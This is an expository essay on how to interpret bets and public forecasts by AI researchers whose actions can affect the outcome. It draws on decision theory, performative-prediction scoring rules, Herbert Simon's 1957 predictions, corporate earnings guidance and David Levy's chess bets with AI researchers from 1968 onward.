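# How to read bets and forecasts by AI researchers on outcomes they can affect

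## What a bet shows when the bettor can affect the outcome

Since the 1950s, people who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems have bet on and publicly forecast what those systems will do and when. Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, made a well-known set of forecasts in 1957. From 1968, the chess player David Levy bet money against several AI researchers. Heads of AI labs now name dates by which they expect their systems to do much of the labs' own research. Each prediction concerns a milestone, meaning a stated AI capability, result or release, usually with a date.

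A bet is harder to interpret when the bettor can affect the outcome. A meteorologist who bets on rain can't affect the weather, but a research director who bets that her laboratory will release a certain model by June can move staff onto the project or delay the release until July. Her odds may reflect what she believes will happen, but they may also reflect a plan or a promise she has already made to investors.

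A bettor's influence is different from her inside information, though the two are easy to confuse. Influence is how much a person's choices can change the chance of reaching a milestone by its date. Inside information is non-public knowledge of an outcome. A contractor who prints the launch posters has inside information but no influence. If the director hasn't decided on the date, she has plenty of influence but little inside information yet.

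### From odds to a probability

Someone who stakes 2 to win 1 gains 1 if the event happens and loses 2 if it doesn't. If the event has probability p, the bet breaks even when p × 1 = (1 − p) × 2, which gives p = 2/3. This break-even probability is called the implied probability. It equals the stake divided by the total the bettor would collect on winning, including her stake. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, gives the example of a bet that costs 90 and pays 200, for an implied probability of 0.45.

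A single accepted bet gives only a lower bound on the bettor's probability. Someone who stakes 2 to win 1 presumably thinks the chance of winning is at least two in three, but may put it at 95%. To get a single number, decision theorists look for the price at which a person would be equally willing to buy or sell the bet. They call that price divided by the payout her betting rate.

Inferring a belief from a betting rate requires some further assumptions. The bettor must value money in proportion to its amount. She must not be gambling for fun, or suspect that whoever offers the bet knows something she doesn't. The bet must also not affect whether the event happens.

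Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who did most to establish betting as a way to measure belief, held in *Truth and Probability* (1926) that the strength of a belief lies in how far a person is prepared to act on it. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) recounts that he thought betting a "fundamentally sound" way to measure this, and treated even a walk to the station as a bet that the train will run. But he also saw part of the problem, warning that offering someone a bet may change the opinion it is meant to measure, much as putting a charge into an electric field disturbs the field.

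Ramsey's caveat is about the bettor's opinion, but a bet can also change how likely the event is, which gives her good reason to change her opinion. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) is almost certain that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. If he were promised a million dollars for falling asleep, though, he would expect to be awake at five in the morning. The prize makes sleep less likely, so the odds he would accept after hearing of it are weak evidence of how well he normally sleeps.

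### Probabilities for one's own acts

Philosophers have debated the extreme version of this problem, where the outcome is entirely up to the bettor, for decades. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that such a bet doesn't measure belief at all. In Rabinowicz's reconstruction, a person can do A or B, and A is worth 4 units of value less to her than B. If she is offered a bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15, the profit of 5 outweighs the loss of 4, so she takes the bet and does A. If the bet instead costs 4 and pays 6, the profit of 2 is too small, and she declines. The ratio of price to payout is two thirds in both cases, so if that ratio measured her belief, she should have treated the two offers alike.

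Isaac Levi uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007). He imagines someone who prefers act a to act b and can buy a bet that pays a fixed prize if she does a. She can make sure she wins by doing a, so she should be willing to pay any price up to the prize, which makes her betting rate 1. If that rate were her probability of doing a, she would be certain of her choice before making it and would have nothing left to decide. Levi concludes that people who are deliberating should not assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between.

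His opponents accept most of the arithmetic but reject the conclusion. Rabinowicz and Hájek both reply that the mistake is to equate belief with a betting rate. Hájek's counterexample is a person torn between two university jobs when one dean adds $10,000 to the salary. She still hasn't decided, but she can reasonably think she is more likely to take that job than she was an hour ago. In a reply that *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes, the philosopher James Joyce grants that "I am likely to do A, so I should do A" is always bad reasoning. He would keep the probability of an act but leave it out when calculating the act's value. Liu and Price think much of the disagreement is verbal, because Joyce counts as beliefs some states that Ramsey would have counted as intentions.

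Both camps accept that a betting rate on an act under the bettor's control does not measure her belief, and for reading a bet this agreement matters more than their dispute. Rabinowicz adds that the same problem applies to any event whose chance depends on what she now chooses, which would include a release date that a director is still considering. Levi grants that the rate does express her belief once she has no control over the matter.

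Rabinowicz also proposes a solution in which the person names a price and commits to taking whichever side of the bet the other party picks, with no idea which it will be. She then has no motive to push the outcome either way. He concedes that such complete ignorance is rare, and it would be even rarer between colleagues who know each other's views.

### Predicting and intending

A tennis player may predict that she will lose a match, based on evidence such as her opponent's serve, or she may decide to throw it because of whatever seems to count in favour of losing. Hieronymi (2026) uses this example in *Prediction and Decision* to show that two people can hold the same view of the future on different grounds.

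Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, describe a runner who has an 80% chance of getting a marathon place by lottery. If she gets one, and nothing outside her control intervenes, there is an 80% chance that she will run. A bookmaker offers the same odds on both outcomes, but the runner can't treat them the same way, because she controls only whether she runs. If she says "I will run, though there is a 20% chance that I won't", the sentence sounds odd because it mixes a resolution with an estimate.

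Laboratory announcements often mix goals with forecasts. A goal is an outcome someone intends to bring about, and they may announce it without thinking it likely. "We will have this by June" can be a goal, a forecast or both, and the wording seldom shows which. The reasons given with it are a better guide. Past schedules and test results suggest a forecast, while an explanation of why June would be good for customers suggests a goal.

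Hieronymi argues that a person can be sure she will do something, on the same evidence that convinces her best friend, and still have to decide whether to do it. She also mentions that someone who doubts her own resolve can make a side bet, so that giving up would cost her money. Such a bet is hard to read as a sign of confidence, since the bettor may have made it because she feared she wouldn't finish.

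### A model of effort and stakes

Most AI milestones fall between outcomes the bettor can't affect, such as the weather, and outcomes she decides, such as which job she takes. She can make a milestone more or less likely but can't decide the outcome alone, and the question is whether the bet gives her enough reason to try to influence it.

Let p0 be the default chance, which is the chance of the milestone if she acts as she would have without the bet or public forecast. Let p1 be the chance after some extra effort, c the cost of that effort to her, and S the payout if the milestone arrives in time. She has already put up her stake and can't get it back by being lazy, so it drops out of the comparison. Without the effort she expects p0 × S. With it she expects p1 × S − c. The bet changes her behaviour only if

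(p1 − p0) × S > c.

Suppose a junior researcher will collect $1,000 if a milestone is reached, and she could raise the chance of that from 0.30 to 0.31 by working weekends. The extra work would add 0.01 × $1,000, or $10, to her expected winnings, and hardly anyone would give up their weekends for that. Her bet therefore barely changes the chance of reaching the milestone, and her odds are reasonable evidence of what she believes.

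A laboratory's leader might raise the chance of winning a bet from 0.30 to 0.70 by reassigning a large team. If the bet pays $10,000, the expected gain is 0.40 × $10,000, or $4,000. A laboratory with a budget of $1 billion a year spends that much in about two minutes. No sensible leader would reassign a large team for $4,000, so the money probably doesn't affect the outcome here either.

Her odds are still harder to interpret than the junior researcher's. If she had already decided to reassign the team for reasons unrelated to the bet, the default chance was already 0.70. An outsider who sees her bet at odds implying 0.65 can't tell whether her confidence comes from a promising method or from her decision to reassign the team.

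Her betting rate is harder to interpret when the effort is small enough to be worth making. Suppose she values the trouble of the reassignment at only $1,000. She could pay up to 0.70 × $10,000 − $1,000 = $6,000 for the bet and still break even. Her betting rate would be 0.60, which is neither the chance without the effort nor the chance with it. In general, when the effort is worth making, the rate is p1 − c/S, where p1 is the chance with the effort, c is the dollar value she puts on the trouble, and S is the bet's payout.

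A public forecast adds a reputational stake, which is the standing a person gains or loses when the prediction comes true or fails. If R is the difference, in money, between being publicly right and publicly wrong, the condition becomes (p1 − p0) × (S + R) > c. With an R of $5 million, the leader's effort is worth 0.40 × $5,010,000, or about $2 million. The $5 million is an assumption, but not an unreasonable one for someone whose standing affects investment and hiring.

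Even $2 million is less than eighteen hours of spending at the same laboratory. An owner who paid all the bills and cared only about the forecast wouldn't reorganise the laboratory for that either. But the laboratory pays for the salaries and computers, while its leader receives a good part of the credit or embarrassment. For her, reorganising may mean only some bad-tempered meetings and a year's delay to a favourite project. Compared with that, $2 million is a lot, so a public forecast can influence a leader even when a cash bet can't. The forecast may then become self-fulfilling, meaning that its publication makes the predicted outcome more likely. Simon had analysed this possibility before he made his own predictions about AI.

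### Delay, and the other laboratories

The same inequality applies to someone who bets against a milestone and gains by slowing it down. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) works out what happens when both kinds of bettor work at the same company and trade in an internal market, where contracts pay out if, say, a project meets its deadline. Google, Ford and Koch Industries have run such markets, and *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) lists traders with ulterior motives among the difficulties.

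In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, optimists buy the contract and help the project along, while pessimists sell it and hold the project back. Much of this effort cancels out and is wasted. It usually doesn't cancel exactly, because the same effort moves a probability near one half further than an extreme one. Effort that lifts 0.50 to 0.55 lifts 0.90 only to about 0.92. The trader whose belief is nearer to one half therefore gains more from the same effort and works harder. That trader is the optimist when the evidence points towards failure and the pessimist when it points towards success.

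Inside a laboratory, delaying a release is probably easier than hastening it. Suppose a release needs five independent steps, each with a 0.8 chance of being ready in time. The chance of making the date is 0.8^5, or about 0.33. An employee who makes her own step certain raises it to 0.8^4, or about 0.41. An employee who blocks her step lowers it to zero. Blocking changes the chance four times as much, and it may take no more than a request for another round of tests. A bet that a release will miss its date therefore deserves extra suspicion when it comes from someone whose approval the release needs, although the risk of getting caught and losing her job will restrain her.

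However, a veto stops only one laboratory. Suppose the milestone counts no matter who reaches it, and three other laboratories each have an independent 0.2 chance. Even if a leader shuts down her own project, the chance that at least one of the others reaches the milestone is 1 − 0.8^3 = 0.488. Similarly, Chakraborty and Das's model of prediction markets in *Trading On A Rigged Game* allows for people who help decide the outcome but hold no bet.

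Rivals weaken the power to hasten as well. Raising her own laboratory's chance from 0.30 to 0.70 lifts the chance for all four from about 0.64 to 0.85, a gain of roughly 0.20 where it had been 0.40. The wording of the bet thus cuts the value of effort almost in half:

| Bettor and stake | Value of effort if only her laboratory counts | Value of effort if any of the four counts |
|---|---|---|
| Junior researcher, $1,000 | $10 | about $5 |
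| Leader, $10,000 | $4,000 | about $2,050 |
| Leader, $10,000 plus a $5 million reputational stake | about $2 million | about $1 million |

The rivals' chances are probably not independent. Laboratories hire each other's staff and read each other's papers, and one obstacle may stop them all. If the three rivals always succeeded or failed together, the chance that any of them succeeded would be 0.2, and the veto would be worth much more.

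### Doing the work, timing the release, grading the result

So far "effort" has covered several powers that usually belong to different people. The most obvious is doing the work, but for most individuals it is also the weakest, because a large project has many contributors and a method may fail however hard they try. The junior researcher's single percentage point is an example of this power.

Few people can decide when a model is released. Once the model exists, an executive may be able to bring the probability of a June launch close to 1 or 0 with one decision. Her bet on the date then resembles Levi's example, and her odds mostly reflect what she would like to do.

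A bettor may also be able to define or grade success. Every bet needs a resolution, the decision, under agreed terms, on whether the predicted event happened. A claim that AI "does most of our research" can be read in many ways. Suppose a strict reading has a 0.30 chance of coming true and a loose one has 0.90. Someone who can choose the reading afterwards gains, on average, 0.60 × $1,000 = $600 on a $1,000 payout by picking the more favorable one. This takes only a paragraph of writing and no influence over the technology, so even a small bet can matter. Fixed wording and an outside judge address this problem, but they don't stop a bettor from influencing the release date.

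### The case for trusting insiders

Hájek draws almost the opposite lesson from a person's control over her own acts. He argues that it would be strange if onlookers could assign probabilities to her choice and she, with better evidence, could not. She has the evidence they have, such as how she behaved last time, and she also notices inclinations of her own that nobody else can see. She makes the choice herself ("You get to make the news", as Hájek puts it), so she learns of it before anyone else.

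The argument also applies well to laboratories. A director may know how the latest tests went, how much slack the schedule has, and whether she will approve the launch. For a customer who only wants to know whether the model will be out by June, her influence is a reason to listen to her. A forecast of 0.70 is as good when it is based on a signed order as when it is based on a promising method. Lowering her forecast to the probability of a launch without the order would make it worse.

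Someone who wants to know how hard the technical problem is, or how soon a laboratory with other priorities would solve it, needs the default chance, which the director's odds may not reflect. A sincere intention can also be unreliable, since many people who miss marathons fully meant to run them. Marušić and Schwenkler hold that a runner can reasonably conclude that she will run one without enough evidence to predict it.

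The insider's advantage also depends on whether she can decide the outcome or only work toward it. A director's forecast that a finished model will ship in March is good evidence that it will. But her forecast that its successor will do a researcher's job within a year is only about as reliable as any well-informed colleague's, because intending to solve a problem tells her very little about whether the method will work.

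## Herbert Simon's theory of public predictions and his 1957 forecast for AI

In 1954, three years before his AI forecasts, Herbert Simon published a paper on election predictions. Suppose a newspaper reports that a candidate will get 55% of the vote. Some voters may switch to the likely winner, and others may rally to the underdog. Either shift can make the forecast wrong, even if it would have been right had it not been published. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible for this reason. Simon, who learned of the problem from Friedrich Hayek (Perdomo, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, 2025), showed that Morgenstern had been too pessimistic.

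Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, reached the same result in the same year for the price of a commodity. Suppliers who believe a forecast of high prices may produce more, which pushes the price down. The forecast is then self-defeating, meaning that publishing it makes the predicted outcome less likely. Simon's bandwagon voters instead make a forecast self-fulfilling.

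### Finding a forecast that stays accurate

Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability f for a milestone, and let g(f) be the milestone's true probability once everyone has reacted to the forecast. The forecast is accurate if f = g(f), that is, if f is a fixed point of g.

An accurate forecast exists whenever g is continuous, meaning that a slight change in the announcement never makes the true chance jump. Both 1954 papers proved this with a theorem of the topologist L. E. J. Brouwer, which also covers forecasts of several quantities at once. For a single probability, the true chance can't be lower than the forecast at f = 0 or higher than it at f = 1. If g has no jumps, the two must therefore be equal at some f from 0 to 1.

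Suppose a laboratory leader's confidence attracts staff and money, so that when she announces a probability of success f, the true probability becomes g(f) = 0.1 + 0.8f. If she announces 0.9, the true probability becomes 0.82, and if she announces 0.2, it becomes 0.26. The only accurate forecast is 0.5, since 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5.

That accurate forecast may be far from the default chance. Suppose that before she speaks everyone assumes a chance of 0.25 and acts on it, which makes the true chance 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.30. A private forecast of 0.30 would be correct, but publishing it would raise the chance to 0.34. Her public forecast is accurate only if she says 0.5. That is the project's true chance once she has published it, but an outsider who takes it as the chance before she spoke will overrate how the project was already going by 20 percentage points.

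Now suppose that confident forecasts make her staff complacent, so that g(f) = 0.8 − 0.6f. Announcing 0.9 lowers the true chance to 0.26, while announcing 0.1 raises it to 0.74. The accurate forecast is again 0.5. If she started at 0.9 and kept announcing the chance that her last forecast produced, her next forecasts would be 0.26, 0.64, 0.41 and 0.55, getting steadily closer to 0.5.

The theorem is of limited use to a forecaster because she usually gets only one attempt. To find the accurate value on that attempt, she must already know g, including how far people will believe her. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that public forecasters may never learn g, even when an accurate forecast exists.

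Sometimes no forecast would be accurate once published. Suppose the leader will halt the project if the published chance of success passes 0.6, perhaps because success would be dangerous without more preparation. The true chance is 0.7 for any forecast up to 0.6 and 0.2 for any forecast above it. Every forecast up to 0.6 is then at least 0.1 too low, and every higher one is more than 0.4 too high. A safety policy that takes effect once a laboratory expects a certain capability could produce a drop like this. Economists have found the same problem in less contrived settings. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) showed that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

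A forecaster can partly avoid this problem by randomising. If she announces 0.60 four times out of five and 0.61 the rest of the time, her average forecast is 0.602 and the milestone arrives in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 60% of cases, so her forecasts look accurate to anyone who rounds to one decimal place. Perdomo proves that randomised forecasts can achieve this kind of accuracy however abruptly people react, and that a forecaster can learn to make them from past results without knowing g beforehand. But this requires many similar forecasts, and a laboratory reaches a given milestone only once. Anyone who hears "0.60" and knows the leader's rule can also work out that the chance is 0.7.

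### Grading a forecast that changes the outcome

Forecasting contests often grade probabilities by squared error, also known as the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event probability f, her error is (1 − f)² if it happens and f² if it doesn't. When the forecast has no effect on the event, she gets the lowest expected error by announcing the probability she believes. Statisticians call a grading method with this property a proper scoring rule. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote an early paper on such rules in 1956. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes his explicit assumption that the forecaster can't influence the event.

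Without that assumption, the accurate forecast may score badly. In the first example, where confidence attracts staff and money, a leader who announces 0.5 has an expected error of 0.25. If she announces 1, the true chance becomes 0.9 and her expected error is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. If she announces 0, the true chance becomes 0.1 and her expected error is also 0.1. Either extreme scores better than the accurate forecast of 0.5, and if she also wants the milestone to happen, she'll choose 1.

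The reason is that the expected error has two parts:

(f − g)² + g(1 − g).

The first part measures how inaccurate the forecast is. The second measures how unpredictable the event is and is largest when the true chance is one half. By announcing 1, the leader adds 0.01 to the first part but cuts the second from 0.25 to 0.09.

| How the true chance responds | Accurate forecast | Forecast with the lowest expected error |
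|---|---|---|
| Self-fulfilling, 0.1 + 0.8f | 0.5 (error 0.25) | 0 or 1 (error 0.10) |
| Self-defeating, 0.8 − 0.6f | 0.5 (error 0.25) | 0.5 (error 0.25) |
| Halt above 0.6 | none | 0.6 (error 0.22) |

In the self-defeating example, the leader does best by being honest only because the accurate forecast is exactly one half. If g were 0.96 − 0.6f, the accurate forecast would be 0.6, but the leader would do best to announce 0.57, which would make the true chance 0.62.

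Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, showed that for any strictly proper scoring rule, people could react to forecasts in ways that keep the only accurate forecast from getting the best expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, a best-scoring forecast that lies strictly between the extremes is almost never accurate. For an event with two outcomes, the grader can design a rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as desired, but the stakes become extremely uneven. In their example, the grader pays an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

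They also simulated 948 random reactions with five possible outcomes, scoring forecasts by squared error. The best-scoring forecasts were on average a distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. These are toy cases, and nobody has measured g for an AI laboratory. But Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already found the same incentive to manipulate events in a different model, so the incentive doesn't depend on one choice of equations.

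Accuracy doesn't always determine which forecast to publish, because more than one can be accurate. In another example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper predicts the probability that depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Any of three forecasts, 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, would be accurate once readers had reacted to it. The editor could publish 0.9 and help cause the bank to fail, and the forecast would still be accurate.

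### Four predictions at a banquet

On 14 November 1957, Simon gave an after-dinner address to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written it with Allen Newell, his main collaborator in AI, and they published it the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing; would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem; and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

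Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of the address, including the evidence for these claims. Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw had a program that found proofs in logic. Another computer played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several had been programmed with the rudiments of chess. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was composing music. Simon said he based his predictions on these results and on the speed of research. The predictions therefore look like sincere forecasts, though he attached no probabilities to them.

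Newell, Shaw and Simon were also writing a chess program, later known as NSS from their initials. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (1997) places it in a burst of work that began in autumn 1955. Simon was thus predicting the success of a field in which he was competing, although he told Doug Stewart of *Omni* magazine that their program was meant to explore how people play chess rather than how a computer could (*Herbert A. Simon*, Stewart, 1994). It played badly enough to lose to a ten-year-old, whom Simon described as "pretty bright".

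Hans Berliner, a strong chess player who later built chess machines, judged the program's prospects better than the insiders who knew it. He had read about the program and laughed at the prediction. In a memoir that Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* reproduces, he writes that he saw nothing in the program resembling even master-level play.

The chess prediction came true in May 1997, almost forty years after the address, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. Simon admitted to Stewart that he had been wrong by "a factor of four". He claimed that the other three had come true within ten years, conceding only that people might quibble with the word "most" in the prediction about psychology.

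In 1994, Simon counted his music prediction as fulfilled because several professional musicians had found computer compositions from Illinois aesthetically interesting when he played them without saying where they came from. But the 1957 prediction required critics to accept the music as having "considerable aesthetic value". Simon had also told his audience at the banquet that a competent judge already found the ILLIAC's music aesthetically interesting, so by his 1994 standard the prediction had come true before he made it.

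Simon's theorem prediction was also weaker in the interview than in 1957. He had forecast that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, but in the interview he spoke only of proving a significant one, and he didn't say which. A much better fit came in 1996, when William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since the 1930s. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI and a friend of Simon's, writes in the *Herbert Simon* chapter of *This Could Be Important* that the four predictions "weren't soon to be fulfilled" and that Simon's explanation wasn't entirely convincing.

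### Simon's alibi

Simon offered Stewart what he called an alibi for the chess prediction. He had expected such an exciting field to attract far more work on chess programs than it did. If so, his forecast depended on an unstated condition that was mostly up to other people to meet. His own extra effort could hardly have changed the chance of a computer champion by 1967.

The alibi is probably only part of the explanation. In the foreword to a 1990 book on computer chess, Marsland and Schaeffer blame the failure on a gross underestimate of how complex human thought is and how hard it is to model. Computers were also very slow. Grandmaster Yasser Seirawan writes in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) that Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second. If computing speed doubled every two years, a similar machine in 1967 would have managed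 about 6,000. More chess research couldn't have made up that difference by itself. In the same article, Simon and Toshinori Munakata credit chess knowledge for most of Deep Blue's improvement since the previous year, because its speed had only doubled in that time. That is a fair point about one year, but it doesn't show that a slow machine could have beaten Kasparov.

Simon also had a defence that didn't require the prediction to be right. Berliner recalls him saying, in later years, that such predictions were important for science because they "galvanized the field" towards certain goals. On this view, the 1957 forecast was partly a goal for other people, and Simon hoped it would be self-fulfilling. He would certainly have understood how a public prediction could affect its outcome, since he had written about this in his 1954 paper. However, Berliner is reporting conversations from long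 after the event, and in the address itself Simon argued from existing programs, so he may have come up with this justification only after the forecast needed defending.

It is hard to find evidence that Simon's prediction galvanised researchers. Berliner says the prediction made him laugh, and that he was encouraged to try writing a chess program by the work of Richard Greenblatt, whose program at MIT was much stronger than its predecessors. But when Simon met Berliner in 1967, he suggested that Berliner visit Carnegie Mellon, Simon's university, and Berliner enrolled there two years later. Carnegie Mellon became a centre of computer chess, where researchers built Hitech and Deep Thought. Murray Campbell, who worked on Deep Thought, later worked on Deep Blue at IBM. If Simon helped to bring about Deep Blue's 1997 victory, he probably did it by recruiting people, and this worked far too slowly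 for his ten-year forecast to come true.

The forecast did put Simon's reputation at stake. George Baylor, a student who wrote a chess program with Simon in the 1960s, remembers that Simon would have liked him to continue with chess for his doctorate, and adds that Simon "was stuck with his prediction". In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), an email exchange with a computer scientist, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He wrote that he would make them again in an equivalent position, for the same reasons.

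### Managers who forecast their own profits

One scientist's predictions can't show how often people change results to fit their forecasts. Company managers provide far more evidence, because many publish forecasts of profits that they then help to earn and report. They have some discretion over the reported figure through accruals, which are amounts that count towards profit before or after cash changes hands. If a manager has forecast a profit of $100 million but is heading for $97 million, she can cut $3 million from her estimate of the bills that customers won't pay. The company then meets its forecast without selling anything more.

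Researchers look for this by estimating the accruals a company would normally report and treating any excess as a sign of adjustment. Using this method, the accounting researcher Ron Kasznik found in 1999 that companies whose profits fell below their own annual forecasts had unusually high accruals. Their managers had apparently tried but failed to close the gap. *Short-term earnings guidance and accrual-based earnings management* (Call, Chen and colleagues, 2013) summarises this result and Kasznik's proposed explanation, that the managers feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations.

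Call and colleagues themselves found the opposite for quarterly forecasts. They matched companies that issued these forecasts with similar companies that didn't, taking account of size, performance and how predictable profits were. The forecasters had smaller abnormal accruals, and regular forecasters had smaller ones than less regular forecasters. One possible reason is that frequent forecasts keep investors' expectations close to managers' own, so managers have less of a gap to close. Another is that shareholders can more easily check on managers who forecast.

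Call and colleagues also found no difference in the size of abnormal accruals between companies that issued only annual forecasts and matched companies that issued none. This weakens the case that annual forecasts generally lead to manipulation. It doesn't contradict Kasznik, who found adjustment among managers about to miss their forecasts, because an average over all forecasters could easily hide that group.

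Managers can also change the business itself, but the evidence on whether forecasters do this more is mixed. Call and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which Cheng, Subramanyam and Zhang found that companies issuing frequent forecasts invested significantly less in research and development than occasional forecasters. But in supplementary tests of cash flows, production costs and discretionary spending, Call and colleagues found less manipulation of this kind among forecasters.

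### Herding and exaggeration

Concern for reputation can also distort a forecast before anyone acts to change the outcome. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, model forecasters who want to look well informed. Suppose most researchers expect a milestone in 2036, one forecaster's private evidence points to 2028, and the two deserve equal weight. Her honest forecast is 2032. Readers will think her well informed if her private evidence seems to have been close to the truth, and her best guess at the truth is 2032. If they take forecasts at face value, she can expect to look best by pretending that her evidence pointed to 2032. She therefore publishes 2034, the average of 2032 and the 2036 that most researchers expect.

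Sensible readers will expect this and correct for it, so in the model's equilibrium the forecasts are less precise than honest ones but not biased towards the consensus. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the theory in a laboratory experiment. People reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, but the experiment also found two patterns that the theory doesn't explain.

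A contest in which only the best forecaster wins has the opposite effect. It gives the forecaster in the example a reason to publish a date earlier than 2032, because if the milestone arrives early, few rivals will have predicted it and the winner will share the credit with hardly anyone. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that real forecasting errors fit the contest theory better, since forecasters who depart from the consensus tend to go too far.

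Leaders of AI laboratories face both pressures, and the contest seems stronger for anyone competing for investors and staff. But the model assumes that forecasters can't affect the outcome. A leader who can affect it risks less by exaggerating. With g(f) = 0.1 + 0.8f, announcing 0.9 overstates the true chance by only 0.08. If her announcement had no effect and the chance stayed at 0.30, she would overstate it by 0.60. A good forecasting record is therefore weaker evidence of good judgement for her than for an outsider.

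The evidence on profits applies best to milestones that a laboratory measures for itself, such as the share of its research done by AI. A laboratory may lack even the common standards and outside auditor that accountants have. The evidence applies poorly to hard technical problems, because a manager whose profit is 3% short can make up the difference by adjusting the accounts, but no such adjustment will make a failed method work. Simon could judge for himself whether the music was good enough, and he decided that it was. He could not decide the result of the chess championship, which is the only one of the four predictions he admitted getting wrong.

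## David Levy's chess bets with AI researchers, 1968 to 1989

Simon's ten-year deadline passed in November 1967 with no computer close to winning the world chess title. Nine months later, John McCarthy was in Edinburgh for an annual workshop held by Donald Michie, Britain's leading AI researcher. At a party, McCarthy lost a friendly game to David Levy, the Scottish champion, and told him that a program would beat him within ten years, a much easier target than the world title.

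Levy thought this was nonsense. A few weeks earlier he had easily beaten a program that Alan Kotok had written in the early 1960s. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), he recalls offering to bet £500, a figure he "plucked out of the air" and didn't expect McCarthy to accept. McCarthy called across to Michie, who asked, "Can I have half the bet?" The three shook hands. Levy would win if no program had defeated him by the end of August 1978, but nobody wrote the terms down. Levy and Newborn (1982) tell much the same story in *The Levy Bet*.

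Levy mentions no odds, so the bet was presumably at even money, which implies a 50% chance of winning and probably understates his confidence. He earned £895 a year as a programming assistant at Glasgow University, so the stake was more than half his annual pay, and losing it would have hurt more than winning it would have helped. If he had £895 in all and valued each doubling of his money equally, he should have taken the bet only if he thought his chance of winning was at least 65%. He says he was absolutely certain, though he also says there was a lot of alcohol around. McCarthy's £250 is weaker evidence of confidence, since a Stanford professor could more easily afford to lose it.

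Seymour Papert of MIT, whom Levy met at another of Michie's workshops, was even more dismissive and wanted to bet that a program would beat Levy within five years. Levy said that would be unfair to Papert and accepted a £250 bet on the original terms. Ed Kozdrowicki, who had written a chess program called COKO with Dennis Cooper, added £250 in or after 1971. In about 1974 Michie doubled his share to £500, which brought the total to £1,250.

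### How much the researchers could do

All four would win the bet if anyone's program beat Levy, so they could wait for others to build one. McCarthy had used an improved version of Kotok's chess program in a correspondence match against a Soviet program, which he lost 3–1 in 1967 (the Computer History Museum's *John McCarthy, artificial intelligence pioneer, playing chess at Stanford's IBM 7090* gives the result). He could presumably have had students work on a successor, but there is little sign that he tried to build a program to beat Levy.

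Papert isn't known for any chess program. Richard Greenblatt wrote the strong one at MIT, which Levy remembers beating on a visit. Kozdrowicki had the most direct influence on the outcome when he made his bet, because he was entering his own program, COKO, in tournaments, though it was only one of many entrants.

None of the four belonged to the team behind Chess, the program that came closest to beating Levy. David Slate and Larry Atkin wrote it at Northwestern University. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)*, its versions had won eight of the ten North American championships by 1979, as well as the 1977 world championship. McCarthy, Papert and Kozdrowicki were therefore mostly forecasting other people's work. Their bets are fairly good evidence of their beliefs, which were too optimistic.

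### Michie's bet on a program he hadn't written

Michie's case differs in that, when he rang Levy to double his stake, he also proposed a side bet that if Levy lost, it would be to a program Michie had developed or helped to develop. Levy accepted. He understood that Michie meant to take up chess programming, either writing the code himself or leading a team, and believed his ideas would win.

Levy doesn't say how much money was on the side bet or what would happen to it if no program beat him. Presumably it would lapse, so its odds would reflect the chance that the winning program was Michie's, given that some program won. If Michie's program had a 6% chance of being the first to beat Levy and all other programs together had a 4% chance, that conditional chance would be 0.06/0.10, or 60%. Backing Michie's program at even money would then be worthwhile, even with a 90% chance that no program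 would beat Levy.

But Michie had also just doubled his main bet. If both bets were at even money, he should have thought it at least 50% likely that some program would win and, if one did, at least 50% likely that it would be his. Together, these imply at least a 25% chance that a program he hadn't yet written would beat Levy within about four years. If the extra £250 was instead to pay out only when Michie's own program won, he should have put that chance at 50% or more.

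To reach either figure, Michie had to carry out his plan and the plan had to work. Suppose he was 90% sure to start the project and gave it a 30% chance of success. The overall chance would be 27%, barely enough to justify both bets. He had almost complete control over the first number, since he could decide whether to start, but the second depended on whether his ideas were any good. An outsider who heard of the side bet in 1974 could reasonably infer that Michie meant to try, but should have learned much less about whether a program would beat Levy.

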